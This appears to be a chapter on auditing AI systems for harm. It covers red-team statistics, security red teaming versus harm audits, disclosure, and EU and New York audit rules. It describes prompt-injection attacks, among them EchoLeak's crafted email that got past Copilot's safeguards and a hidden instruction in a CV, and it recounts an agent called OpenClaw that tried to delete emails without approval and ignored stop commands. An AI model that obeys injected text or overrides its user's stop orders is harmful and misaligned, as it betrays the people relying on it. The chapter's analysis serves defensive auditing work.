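The simplest calculation turns a chance per try into a chance over many tries. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

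1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try has a 2% chance of success and an attacker makes 50 independent tries, the chance that every try fails is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the attacker has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A company could truthfully say that its filter stops 98% of attempts even though most people who tried 50 times would get through.

The formula assumes that every harmful request is equally likely to succeed, which is rarely true. Suppose a team tests 100 requests and the average success rate is 2%. If each request works 2% of the time, about 64 of them will have worked at least once after 50 tries each. But if two requests always work and the other 98 never do, only two will have worked after 50 tries. These systems need different repairs, because the first system's filter occasionally fails on every request, while the second has two specific flaws that an engineer could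 probably fix in a day.

Chouldechova and colleagues saw something similar when they made Llama 2's answers more varied. The average success rate on a single try mostly stayed at around 20%, but the success rate over 49 tries rose because more of the requests that had almost never worked now had a small chance of working. An audit team should therefore record the result of every try for every request, since nobody can recover those details from a single percentage.

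### No failures so far

A test that finds nothing also needs interpreting. Suppose a team tries 300 times and the system never fails. The true failure rate could be zero, but it could also be low enough for the team to have been lucky. The usual approach is to find the highest rate at which a clean result would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

When a test finds no failures, dividing three by the number of tries gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate. Zero failures in 300 tries is therefore compatible with a failure rate near 1%. If the product handles 50,000 similar conversations a day, that could mean 500 failures a day. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tries without a failure, which is a good reason to automate the testing.

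A study with few people can rule out very little. If none of ARIA's 19 field testers had encountered a particular failure, it could still have affected about 15% of people like them. That upper limit applies only to the kind of use the team tested. A team that asks 300 polite questions in English learns almost nothing about how the system behaves in Welsh, or after an hour of conversation, when the safety filters in the toys PIRG tested became less reliable.

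Chance can also make a repair look successful. Suppose a system fails 30 of 300 tests before a repair and 18 of 300 afterwards. The failure rate has fallen from 10% to 6%, but the margin of error on that difference is a little over four percentage points either way, so the repair may have done nothing. The team should run more tests before closing the finding.

### When the judge makes mistakes

So far the calculations have assumed that someone always recognises a failure. In practice the judge misses some failures and objects to some perfectly good answers. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it catches, and its specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it passes. If the true failure rate is r, the rate the judge reports will on average be

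observed rate = sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r)

Take a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, which would please most teams. It reports that 10% of answers are failures. Then

0.10 = 0.90r + 0.05(1 − r), so r = 0.05 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 6%

Of 1,000 answers, about 59 are real failures, and the judge catches 53 of them. It also flags 47 of the 941 acceptable answers, so nearly half of the failures it reports are mistakes, even though it classifies about 95% of all answers correctly.

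False alarms matter most when failures are rare. A perfectly safe system would still get a 5% failure rate from this judge, so a company could spend months trying to get below 5% with nothing left to fix. If the observed rate were 3%, the formula would give a negative answer, and the team would know that chance had affected the result or that it had measured the judge's error rates incorrectly.

The correction also makes the result less certain. If the 10% came from 300 answers, sampling error alone gives a range of about 6.6% to 13.4% for the observed rate. After the correction, the true rate could be from 2% to 10%. That range assumes the team knows exactly how good its judge is, which would require people to mark many answers by hand.

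Worse, a judge can make different kinds of errors on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which two systems each fail exactly half the time and the judge marks 80% of each system's answers correctly. The judge catches more of the second system's failures but also flags more of its good answers, so the reported failure rates are 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. A buyer would choose the first, although neither is safer.

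Chouldechova and colleagues cite an example from real systems, a study in which judges often mistook an older Claude model's particular way of declining for compliance but rarely made that mistake with other models. Other researchers found that reported attack success rates fell as answers got longer, perhaps because judges make different mistakes on long answers. A repair that only made a chatbot wordier might therefore seem to work. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each system and each kind of attack. For a retest, that means checking a sample by hand before and after the repair.

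Human annotators also act as judges, and ARIA's couldn't decide in 111 cases. A team can measure a judge's accuracy only if somebody knows the right answer. This is easy enough with a plot spoiler, but with an insult or a stereotype the team first has to agree on what counts as a failure and write it down.

### From a rate to expected harm

Even a perfectly measured rate doesn't say how much harm a system does. For that, the team also has to know how often people are exposed to the failure and how bad it is for them:

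expected harm = exposures × failure rate × average harm per failure

A red team's success rate is measured per attempt, so estimating the number of successful attacks on a deployed service requires multiplying that rate by the number of attempts, not the number of users. Suppose red teamers succeed in 20% of their attempts on a service with 200,000 users. If one user in 1,000 makes one such attempt, there will be 200 attempts and about 40 successes. Multiplying the rate by the number of users would give 40,000 successes, as if every user had attempted an attack. The team can estimate the number of attempts from the logs, though it will miss attackers whose activity looks like ordinary use.

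Two hypothetical faults in a meal planner show why severity matters as well as frequency. Each month, 200,000 people give the planner a budget, and 30% of the recipes they get exceed it by an average of $4. Another 10,000 people mention a nut allergy, and 2% of the recipes they get contain nuts.

| Fault | Exposures a month | Failure rate | Failures a month | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe over budget | 200,000 | 30% | 60,000 | $240,000 of unplanned spending |
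| Nuts in a recipe for someone allergic | 10,000 | 2% | 200 | 4 allergic reactions, if one recipe in 50 gets eaten unnoticed |

The budget fault has 15 times the failure rate and causes 300 times as many failures, yet most people would fix the nut fault first because an allergic reaction can kill. It is better to report the dollars and the allergic reactions separately and let someone with authority decide which fault to fix first. Scoring each fault's severity from 1 to 10 and multiplying would repeat the mistake of the risk priority number.

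Sometimes the team can't estimate the exposures. Very few people want to plan the kind of attack that GAO tested for, and nobody knows how many of them would ask a chatbot, so any figure for expected deaths would depend almost entirely on a guess at that number. The team can still report that the failure is possible, how long it took to produce and how much damage it could do. Those findings are enough to put the failure in Vallor's category of risks that are remote but too serious to ignore.

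## How harm audits differ from security red teaming

GAO's investigators worked much like a security red team. They posed as attackers, gave the companies no warning, and stopped once they had a plan that looked workable. A harm audit includes some similar tests, but it is meant to protect different people, which explains most of the other differences.

| | Security red team | Harm audit |
|---|---|---|
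| Whom it protects | The organisation that owns the system | Everyone the system affects, sometimes against the owner's interests |
| Whom the testers imitate | A realistic attacker | Attackers, and also careless, distressed or ordinary users |
| How they judge success | They got access or data they shouldn't have | People agree, perhaps after an argument, that the result is harmful |
| Typical repair | A patch or a changed setting | A change of purpose, policy or design |
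| Disclosure | To the vendor first, and to the public once there is a fix | No settled procedure |

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes security red teaming as mainly concerned with harm to organisations, such as lost money or reputation. This focus usually protects customers too, because a company that loses their data suffers for it. But sometimes the company gains from the harm. A red team hired to defend YouTube's recommender might have guarded the view counts against fraud, and the ten-year-old's video would still have reached 400,000 views.

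Whom testers imitate matters because the people in most danger aren't always attackers. Microsoft's AI red team plays ordinary users as well as attackers, and Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer is probably worse when the user gets it by accident. That seems right, because someone who tricks a chatbot into discussing self-harm was looking for that answer, while a person in distress may only have wanted company. The team has tested chatbots by playing someone who had lost a loved one and someone who intended self-harm.

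Security testers usually aim to gain unauthorised access to the target, according to CSET, and they have clearly succeeded if they do. Microsoft's testers had no such clear sign when they checked an image generator for gender bias. They asked for scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying anyone's gender, generated 50 images from each prompt and labelled the people by hand. Suppose 40 of the 50 bosses were men. One reviewer might compare that with an even split and another with the share of men among real managers. CSET expects the threat model to define what counts as harmful in a given context, which leaves that judgment to whoever writes the threat model.

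Security flaws and harms also differ in how they are repaired. In another operation, Microsoft's testers found that a video service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program. An attacker could have exploited it to reach internal systems by uploading a malicious file. The service's operators updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. Updating a single component would not fix the image generator. Its makers could retrain it, change how it handles requests that don't mention gender, or advise customers against using it for recruitment brochures, but each option would displease some customers.

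### One email assistant, two reviews

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that reads and summarises their email and can also send and delete messages. A security red team would probably start by sending it a malicious email.

Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, describe an attack of this kind that worked on Microsoft 365 Copilot. A single crafted email could make the assistant leak data without the user clicking on anything. The attack got past both a filter for hidden instructions and a safeguard that removes links. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft patched the flaw and said nobody had exploited it in a real attack.

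A harm auditor would start with the people mentioned in the emails, few of whom agreed to have software summarise them. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) examined summaries by Apple Intelligence's on-device model. In summaries of 200 generated news stories, the model mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53% of the time if the character was White, 64% if Black, and more than 80% if Hispanic or Asian. In 900 ambiguous social scenarios, it invented an association 15% of the time, and 72% of those inventions (about 97) followed a stereotype.

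The ambiguous test cases probably cause more errors than ordinary email would, so error rates in an office are probably lower. But a Google model a third the size of Apple's invented associations in only 6% of cases, so Apple could probably do better. A security tester looking for leaks would have passed all of these summaries.

The auditor would also check whether users can stop the assistant. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes how Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, connected an agent called OpenClaw to an inbox and told it to ask for approval before acting. Yue reported that it tried to delete emails anyway and ignored repeated commands to stop, until Yue shut it down on the computer that was running it. The agent had apparently lost the instruction when its software condensed a long conversation. This is one user's account, but an auditor could easily test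 for the same failure with a dummy inbox. Sensible fixes would be to add a stop button that doesn't depend on the model or to remove the assistant's permission to delete emails.

Security red teaming and harm audits might catch some of the same faults. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that a coding error let Copilot Chat summarise emails labelled confidential. A security tester might have found this while checking permissions, and a harm auditor might have found it while asking what the emails' writers expected. Although no attacker was involved, the repair was an ordinary software fix.

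A harm auditor could easily write an abuse scenario about a scammer's email but lack the skill to get the email past two of Microsoft's safeguards. The audit team would need to hire a security specialist to do that.

### Flaws that nobody can patch

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, but the underlying weakness remains. The software developer Willison (2025) wrote that similar attacks had already appeared in a dozen products.

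In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack on websites to explain why it is so hard to eliminate. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that a model will read. In the older attack, SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by marking what users type as data, which the database will then never treat as a command.

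A language model receives its developer's instructions and a stranger's email as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next, without distinguishing between the two. A job applicant can therefore hide a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may follow that instruction. Developers can make this less likely, but David C doubts that they will ever prevent it completely.

David C therefore advises them to limit the damage that a fooled model can do. One rule is that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. The office assistant could then summarise a stranger's email, but it couldn't search the company's files or send anything while doing so. Users would lose some convenience, because they want an assistant largely to act on incoming mail. If the remaining risk is too high, David C suggests that the task may not suit a language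 model. A harm auditor might reach the same conclusion about a system's purpose.

Security engineers have dealt with unpatchable flaws before. Sinha and colleagues cite Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, and the Border Gateway Protocol, an insecure internet routing system that is too entrenched to replace. Engineers block the attacks they know about, make new ones harder to carry out, and add other layers of defence.

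Sinha and colleagues recommend reporting an unpatchable weakness in AI systems as a class, and each specific version of it as a separate vulnerability. An audit team that kept its records the same way could close the finding on EchoLeak and leave the one on prompt injection open, with an owner and a review date.

### Should AI red teaming be a branch of security?

Sinha and colleagues argue that attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether or not that part is AI, and that most AI products consist of a model surrounded by ordinary software. A team that tests only the model therefore isn't imitating a real attacker.

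Their evidence comes from an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on security red teams. They charted which stages of a red team exercise each paper covered. Every AI paper but no security paper described an attack on an AI component. None of the AI papers reported preparing with the system's owner, scanning the target, analyzing its vulnerabilities or attacking its ordinary software.

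The first contrast is unsurprising, because a paper about AI red teaming almost always involves an attack on AI. The missing stages are better evidence, though published papers are an imperfect record of what teams do. For example, Microsoft's testers scanned the video service and found a flaw in its ordinary software.

Three of the seven authors work at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates reports of security flaws. They therefore recommend methods close to their own, but AI testers could still use them.

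Security teams agree on *rules of engagement* with the system's owner before they start, including what they may attack, what legal protection they have and when they can publish. AI companies' terms of use often don't protect outsiders who test in good faith, so a researcher who reports a fault may have to admit to a breach of contract.

Security teams also study a known adversary's goals, resources and habits, and attack as that adversary would. AI testers often define the attacker only vaguely, and may work hard to make a model reveal something anyone could find with a web search.

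Sinha and colleagues also consider the opposing view, that AI systems differ in kind from other software. Its proponents want separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate bug bounties (rewards for reporting faults). They worry that imposing security's procedures would be wrong for a field changing so quickly.

Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers don't care about the difference. They add that the system has to be tested as a whole, because safe components can combine into an unsafe system, and the right controls can make a system secure even if some of its components are not.

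This is a good answer for harms caused by attackers, but it doesn't help with Apple's summaries or Yue's inbox, where there was no attacker. Sinha and colleagues recognise such harms and advise security teams to consult psychologists or sociologists when an exercise covers them, but somebody first has to decide to include them.

David C's article gives the opposing view some support, because experienced web developers who treat prompt injection like SQL injection may choose the wrong defences. But the defences David C recommends, such as restricting privileges, also come from security.

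### Questioning the whole project

Majumdar and colleagues worry that AI red teams no longer question a project's assumptions. To get them doing so again, they would extend red teaming to seven stages of a system's life: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement.

At inception, the red team asks whether the problem needs AI and what the system must never do. At retirement, it asks what will happen to the stored data and to the people who depend on the system. A security red team seldom gets to ask whether a system should exist, because its clients have usually already decided that.

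*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) similarly finds that testers tend to concentrate on risks that are easy to measure, matter for regulatory compliance or have caused public controversy.

Majumdar and colleagues haven't tested their framework, so it is unclear how often asking whether a project needs AI would stop a bad project. Amsterdam's Participation Council raised a similar objection to Smart Check, but the city continued the project.

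Despite their disagreements, both groups want to test whole systems. Majumdar and colleagues also want AI teams to learn from security, though they admit that security's methods may not transfer well to systems that behave unpredictably and depend so much on their social setting.

The owner of a system shouldn't be the only one deciding which harms count in an audit. Sinha and colleagues list the duties of each side in red teaming, and say the red team must prioritise the goals of the organisation it is testing. That is reasonable when a bank wants to protect its servers, but it would also let the panda's maker forbid any questions about how long children talk to the toy, and the testers would have to comply. A harm audit can still use rules of engagement to control how testers behave.

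### Who hears about a flaw, and when

Security researchers who find a flaw usually follow a process called *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. As CERT/CC describes it, the researcher reports the flaw to the vendor, or to a coordinator if necessary. An analyst checks the report and decides how urgent it is. The vendor then develops and tests a fix, the public learns about both, and users install the fix. CERT/CC recommends assuming that anyone who takes the trouble to report a flaw probably means well.

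A publication deadline discourages vendors from delaying action on a report. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the centre plans to publish 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor, or on another date agreed with the person who reported the flaw. The EchoLeak flaw took roughly three times as long. Willison notes that Aim Labs reported it in January 2025 and that Microsoft had rolled out the fix by 11 June.

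One vendor's fix may not protect another vendor's customers. Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI how they had extracted ChatGPT's training data. OpenAI patched the flaw, but Google later released models that had it too. To prevent this, Majumdar and colleagues want disclosure centres that label each report and forward it to whoever subscribes to that label. Meta, for example, could receive every report about a particular Llama model.

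Coordinated disclosure keeps a flaw secret until there is a fix, because publishing it earlier would help attackers. For many harm findings, secrecy mainly protects the company. Parents who read that the panda tells children where to find knives can take it away immediately, and AI Forensics' percentages wouldn't help anyone attack an iPhone. Auditors should therefore consider each finding separately. They can often warn the public about a harm at once while withholding the instructions for causing it.

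Some companies now have separate channels for the two kinds of finding. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty for serious abuse and safety risks that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. Infosecurity Magazine reports that researchers should still use the security programme if they find that users can reach data or features without permission. OpenAI won't pay for tricks that only make a model rude or get it to repeat easily searchable information. These rules will leave its staff with far fewer reports to read, but it isn't obvious where someone should report biased summaries, which occur without anyone abusing or tricking the model.

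### What Microsoft's red team learned

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018 as a security team, and it has gradually taken on more of the work of a harm audit. At first it looked mainly for conventional security flaws and ways to fool older machine learning models. By October 2024 it had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, and a growing share of those operations tested for harms to people. The team only identifies risks, and the product teams have to fix them.

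Bullwinkel and colleagues found these harms harder to assess than security flaws. A tester can usually reproduce a security flaw, explain it and judge how serious it is. When a chatbot gives a seemingly harmful answer, testers may not know why or how often it would do so again, and they may disagree about whether the answer was harmful.

They conclude that the work of securing AI will never be complete. In theory, a long enough prompt can draw out any answer that a model has some chance of giving. Training can make such prompts harder to find but can't eliminate them. The team therefore aims, as is common in security, to make an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker. Microsoft pursued this aim with its Phi-3 language models by repeatedly attacking and repairing them.

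That aim makes sense against a scammer, who will give up if the scam stops paying. It doesn't help someone in distress who gets a dangerous answer without trying to. For such harms, a company needs a different target, such as a maximum failure rate in conversations with distressed users.

Bullwinkel and colleagues expect engineers to largely bring prompt injection under control, as they did with the buffer overflow, a memory flaw common in the early 2000s. David C has the better argument. Engineers can deal with buffer overflows by separating data from instructions, which current language models can't reliably do.

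In July 2026 Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance, a programme of outside partners. In *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, Microsoft argues that no single internal team has all the languages, regional knowledge and specialist skills that testing now requires. The company has funded 18 university labs on six continents and is recruiting outside specialists to join its own tests.

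One of the labs, Emily Tseng's Sociotechnical Safety Lab at the University of Washington, received $25,000 (Pistorius, 2026, *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*). If the other gifts were about the same size, the total would be around $450,000, less than Amsterdam spent on Smart Check.

The gifts are unrestricted, so the labs can study problems that Microsoft might not have chosen. The specialists will bring knowledge that Microsoft's staff lack. But in the announcement, Microsoft doesn't offer either group a say in whether it should build or release a product.

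## Recurring audits required by law

A company that reviews its own product voluntarily can stop when the findings become awkward, but some laws now require a yearly review. The most elaborate of these laws is the EU's Digital Services Act, under which the European Commission is investigating X over Grok.

The Act's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Their owners include American, Chinese and European companies, among them Meta, Temu and Zalando, according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*. In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT, which it classes as a search engine. The three have until the end of December to comply, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*.

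### The European cycle

Every year the company has to assess the "systemic risks" of its service, which include illegal content and harm to people's rights, elections, public health and children. It must consider how its recommender, moderation and advertising systems affect each risk, and then take reasonable steps to reduce it.

An independent auditor checks at least once a year whether the company has met its duties. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) quotes the three opinions an auditor can give: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is not "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a deadline. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) explains that the company then responds with an implementation report and faces re-evaluation. The company publishes the results of its assessment, the audit and the implementation report, though it may redact sensitive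 passages. It must also keep the supporting documents for at least three years in case a regulator asks for them.

On paper this improves on the cycle that Raji and colleagues designed, because it has a fixed date and a retest.

The company must carry out an extra assessment before launching any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on the risks. TikTok overlooked this step for TikTok Lite Rewards, which gave people points for watching videos, and later withdrew the feature from the EU, as Albert (2025) recalls in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* But nobody has settled what "critical" means. In the first round, the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when to do an extra assessment. They didn't say that any particular feature should have had one, because that would have required them to define the threshold themselves.

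### Marking a company by its own definitions

Much of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) depends on words that need defining, like "timely", "frequently" and "easily accessible". The German judge Daniel Holznagel expected the auditors to define them, but after reading most of the 19 audit reports published at the end of 2024, he found in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that they mostly hadn't. In the Facebook audit, the accounting firm EY used the wording of each duty as its test and added Meta's own definition where Meta had one. EY's contract with Meta barred it from making any legal interpretation.

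EY was therefore checking whether Facebook followed its own interpretation of the law. For example, the Act requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post obviously illegal content. Facebook defines this as seven or more infringements in a year, for which it blocks the user within the region for 24 hours. Holznagel calls this surprisingly friendly to the infringer.

Definitions also differ between companies. The Act requires a "directly and easily accessible" way for users to choose how a platform recommends content. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* compares how companies defined this phrase for their auditors. Pinterest described a pop-up on the home page, followed by a short route through the settings. Snap's definition required the option to be visible and available to all users, which a much worse menu could satisfy. TikTok redacted its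 definition of "easily accessible", so readers can't tell what standard its auditor applied.

Some of this variety was unavoidable in the first year of a new law, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute thinks that early variety can help people find out what works. But it has lasted, and *Click, Branch, Audit* (September 2026) still describes methods for assessing systemic risks under the Act as missing. According to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), the first auditors followed ISAE 3000, a general standard that accountants use when they vouch for something other than past financial information. It helps an auditor gather evidence in an orderly way, but it doesn't show how much harm a recommender may do.

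### What the auditors left out

Auditors also did little testing on the platforms themselves. To check that Facebook confirms receipt when someone reports illegal content, EY inspected a submission and saw that Facebook sent a confirmation. Holznagel had hoped for something more like sending many reports and observing the results. *Beyond the Checkbox* notes that some firms relied heavily on data the platforms had reported about themselves.

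YouTube's auditor went further on one point by comparing recommendations before and after a user changed the settings. X's auditor cut back its planned tests of the platform's recommender because the necessary experts weren't available.

EY, KPMG and Deloitte declined to give an opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of algorithms. EY explained that algorithms may not work as intended and may carry their programmers' biases, but these risks seem like reasons to test them. EY did confirm that YouTube's published list of signals matches its code, but an auditor can do that without learning anything about who ends up watching videos of children.

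Auditors also skipped duties that the Commission was already investigating. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, including those on assessing and reducing systemic risk, because the Commission might hold contrary evidence that EY hadn't seen. An industry group that includes the big accounting firms had recommended this approach, and Albert suspects that the firms also feared liability if the Commission later disagreed with them. Holznagel finds no basis for the approach in the Act. It also leaves the public without an independent opinion on the duties where problems are most likely.

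FTI Consulting audited X in the first round and was the only firm to issue negative opinions on the systemic risk duties. It found that X hadn't properly assessed how its recommender, moderation, advertising and use of data affected these risks. X said it had a separate assessment of its data practices but never provided it. X also had a policy of leaving borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. FTI objected that X treated this policy only as a safeguard, when it could also create risks.

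X refused to carry out these recommendations, citing the Commission's open investigation and the uncertain meaning of the law. For the second round it hired another firm, BDO, which belongs to the industry group and gave no conclusions on the matters under investigation. Changing auditors is legal, and some other EU audit rules require it. Still, of the 19 companies' services that had been through both rounds, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

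### What the grades show

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers the second round, in which 23 services published audits. KPMG audits some of these platforms, so it has an interest in the system looking credible, but its counts are useful. Across the individual duties, positive opinions rose from 72% to 79% and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%.

The overall opinions look far worse, with 19 of the 23 services receiving a negative one, probably because failing a single duty can be enough. The opinions are also inconsistent. X's auditor gave a negative overall opinion because of the Commission's many investigations, while the auditor of Facebook and Instagram cited the same reason for giving no overall opinion.

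The opinions on separate duties are more informative. Auditors gave 87% of services a clean positive opinion on keeping the supporting documents, but only 32% on the yearly risk assessment and 30% on reducing the risks. They often asked for better documentation of how companies assess new features.

A fully positive audit is weak evidence that a service complies with the law. Stripchat, a pornography site, was the only service to receive one in the second round. In 2026 the Commission preliminarily found Stripchat and three other pornography sites in breach of the Act. Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, reports that the Commission criticised their risk assessments and their practice of letting visitors simply declare that they are adults. These findings aren't final, and the Commission may have examined a different period, but the Commission and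 the auditor were assessing compliance with the same law.

### What critics found in the risk assessments

*From First to Second Iteration* (2026), by the European civil society groups Liberties and EPD, reviews how the companies' second-round assessments address risks to elections and public debate. It finds that the companies mostly blame "bad actors", such as foreign governments spreading disinformation, and seldom examine whether ranking posts by engagement or paying people for popular posts makes these risks worse. Meta's reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical, although the two services have different users.

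The assessments list many safeguards but give no baseline figures or measured results, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them worked. They also mention consulting outside groups without showing that anything changed as a result. ECNL's *Five critical lessons from three years of DSA risk assessments* (2026) makes the same criticism of five large platforms, and adds that they pay uneven attention to the EU's languages and countries.

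Liberties and EPD grade the reports on their own scale, from "very weak" to "very strong", and a group that campaigns on elections will want more coverage of them. Holznagel (2025) raises a fairer objection on the companies' behalf. The Act requires them to publish only the results of an assessment, so a thin report may come from thorough work. A regulator can check this by asking for the supporting documents, but readers can't. The Commission refused a request for one large social media company's assessment, and the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2025) treats the refusal as maladministration.

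### The round of late 2026

Companies were still publishing the newest reports in early December. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, used an AI tool that finds exact words to search the available reports, so they may have missed passages that use different terms.

Child safety takes up much more space than before. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, and most companies now compare their practices with them. Snapchat added the risks that children under 13 get onto the app and that criminals recruit children there. Pornhub again refused to verify every visitor's age, arguing that this would endanger adults' privacy and push people to less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI, which X had replaced, rejected the argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

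Generative AI has moved from a list of emerging threats into the main part of platforms' risk assessments. Google now considers the risks to people who talk to AI about suicide or form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. TikTok says it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but doesn't make clear what share of the AI-generated videos on its platform that was. X acknowledges that AI makes "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce, but mostly discusses pictures made elsewhere, even though people used Grok, the chatbot built into X, to make such images that year.

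Vergnolle objects that a company can still decide for itself which services to assess. But auditors will have more to check, because their third cycle adds the EU's code of conduct on disinformation, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*.

### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers that screen candidates with an automated tool to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. Employers must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

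The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, which is the share of one group that the tool selects divided by the share of the group it selects most often. If the tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though anyone suing it for discrimination could use that figure as evidence.

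In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 employers posted no audit, but they did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and the law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions.

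Suppose two employers buy the same software. One automatically rejects everyone who scores below 60, so it needs an audit. The other has a recruiter consider the score alongside the CV and declares that neither counts for more, so it can conclude that it needs no audit. Even if the recruiter followed the score nearly every time, an outsider could hardly tell.

Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because a missing report could mean that the employer broke the law, used an exempt tool or used no tool at all. Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that fair, but an employer that gets an embarrassing result also has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to it.

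The city could have investigated, but it mostly waited for complaints. Job applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they haven't been told about. The New York State Comptroller's audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), found that the responsible department had received two complaints in about two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, three-quarters went to the wrong place. The department had found one problem in its review of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

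### The AI Act and the American commitment

The EU's AI Act will also cover hiring software, along with other uses it classes as high-risk, such as deciding who gets welfare. Providers will have to run a risk management process, and review it regularly, for as long as the system is in use. They must consider both the intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning uses the provider didn't intend but could expect from ordinary human behaviour, such as that of Company F's careless parent.

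These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most such systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Providers of most high-risk systems will be able to check their own compliance without an outside auditor.

Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the rules began. The Act sets no fixed yearly date for the tests, and a company's own staff may do them.

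An EU ban on AI tools for making fake nudes took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle wonders whether the EU needed another rule or should have enforced the ones it had.

In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September, promising to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), reports that they will also set up internal safety teams. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start without an agreed test, much as EY did with Facebook.

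### Which of the three questions the rules ask

None of these regimes covers everything a harm audit would.

| Regime | Assumed interests | Abuse and theft | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Effects on people's rights and on children, with no firm duty to consult them | Abuse, but not theft of a model | Partly, through the effects of recommenders and advertising |
| Local Law 144 | Only differences by sex, race and ethnicity | Neither | No |
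| AI Act, high-risk systems | Effects on people's rights, with attention to children and other vulnerable groups | Foreseeable misuse, and attacks on the system | Not directly |
| AI Act, most capable models | Only through large-scale risks to the public | Both | Not directly |
| US commitment | Depends on the standards | Depends on the standards | Depends on the standards |

Among laws that require recurring audits, the Digital Services Act comes closest to making platforms examine the incentives their own systems create, which is the subject companies report on worst. A platform can describe a foreign propagandist in detail without having to change its product, but if it explains how its ranking rewards the propagandist, it might have to change the ranking.

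The audits required by New York's law don't cover disability, so they could have detected a tool that rejected women but not one that rejected disabled people. They also wouldn't reveal that applicants were padding their CVs.

### Box-ticking, disclosure and change

A good deal of evidence supports the criticism that compulsory audits encourage box-ticking. Companies do best on record-keeping, and auditors often test whether a procedure exists instead of whether it works. If the European Commission is right about Meta's yearly assessments of scam advertisements, repetition doesn't necessarily help. Grades have improved, but that could reflect better behaviour, better paperwork or more lenient auditors. Where auditors found that companies had fixed problems, KPMG saw little evidence that the fixes lasted. Negative opinions rose from 15% to 43% in a year on whether platforms promptly tell people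 what was decided about their report and how to challenge the decision.

But the mandates have forced companies to disclose information they would probably have kept private. Facebook, for example, had to disclose that "frequently" meant seven times a year, and campaigners can now argue that it should mean three. The 391 employers published only 18 bias audits, but job applicants had few such reports to read before the law.

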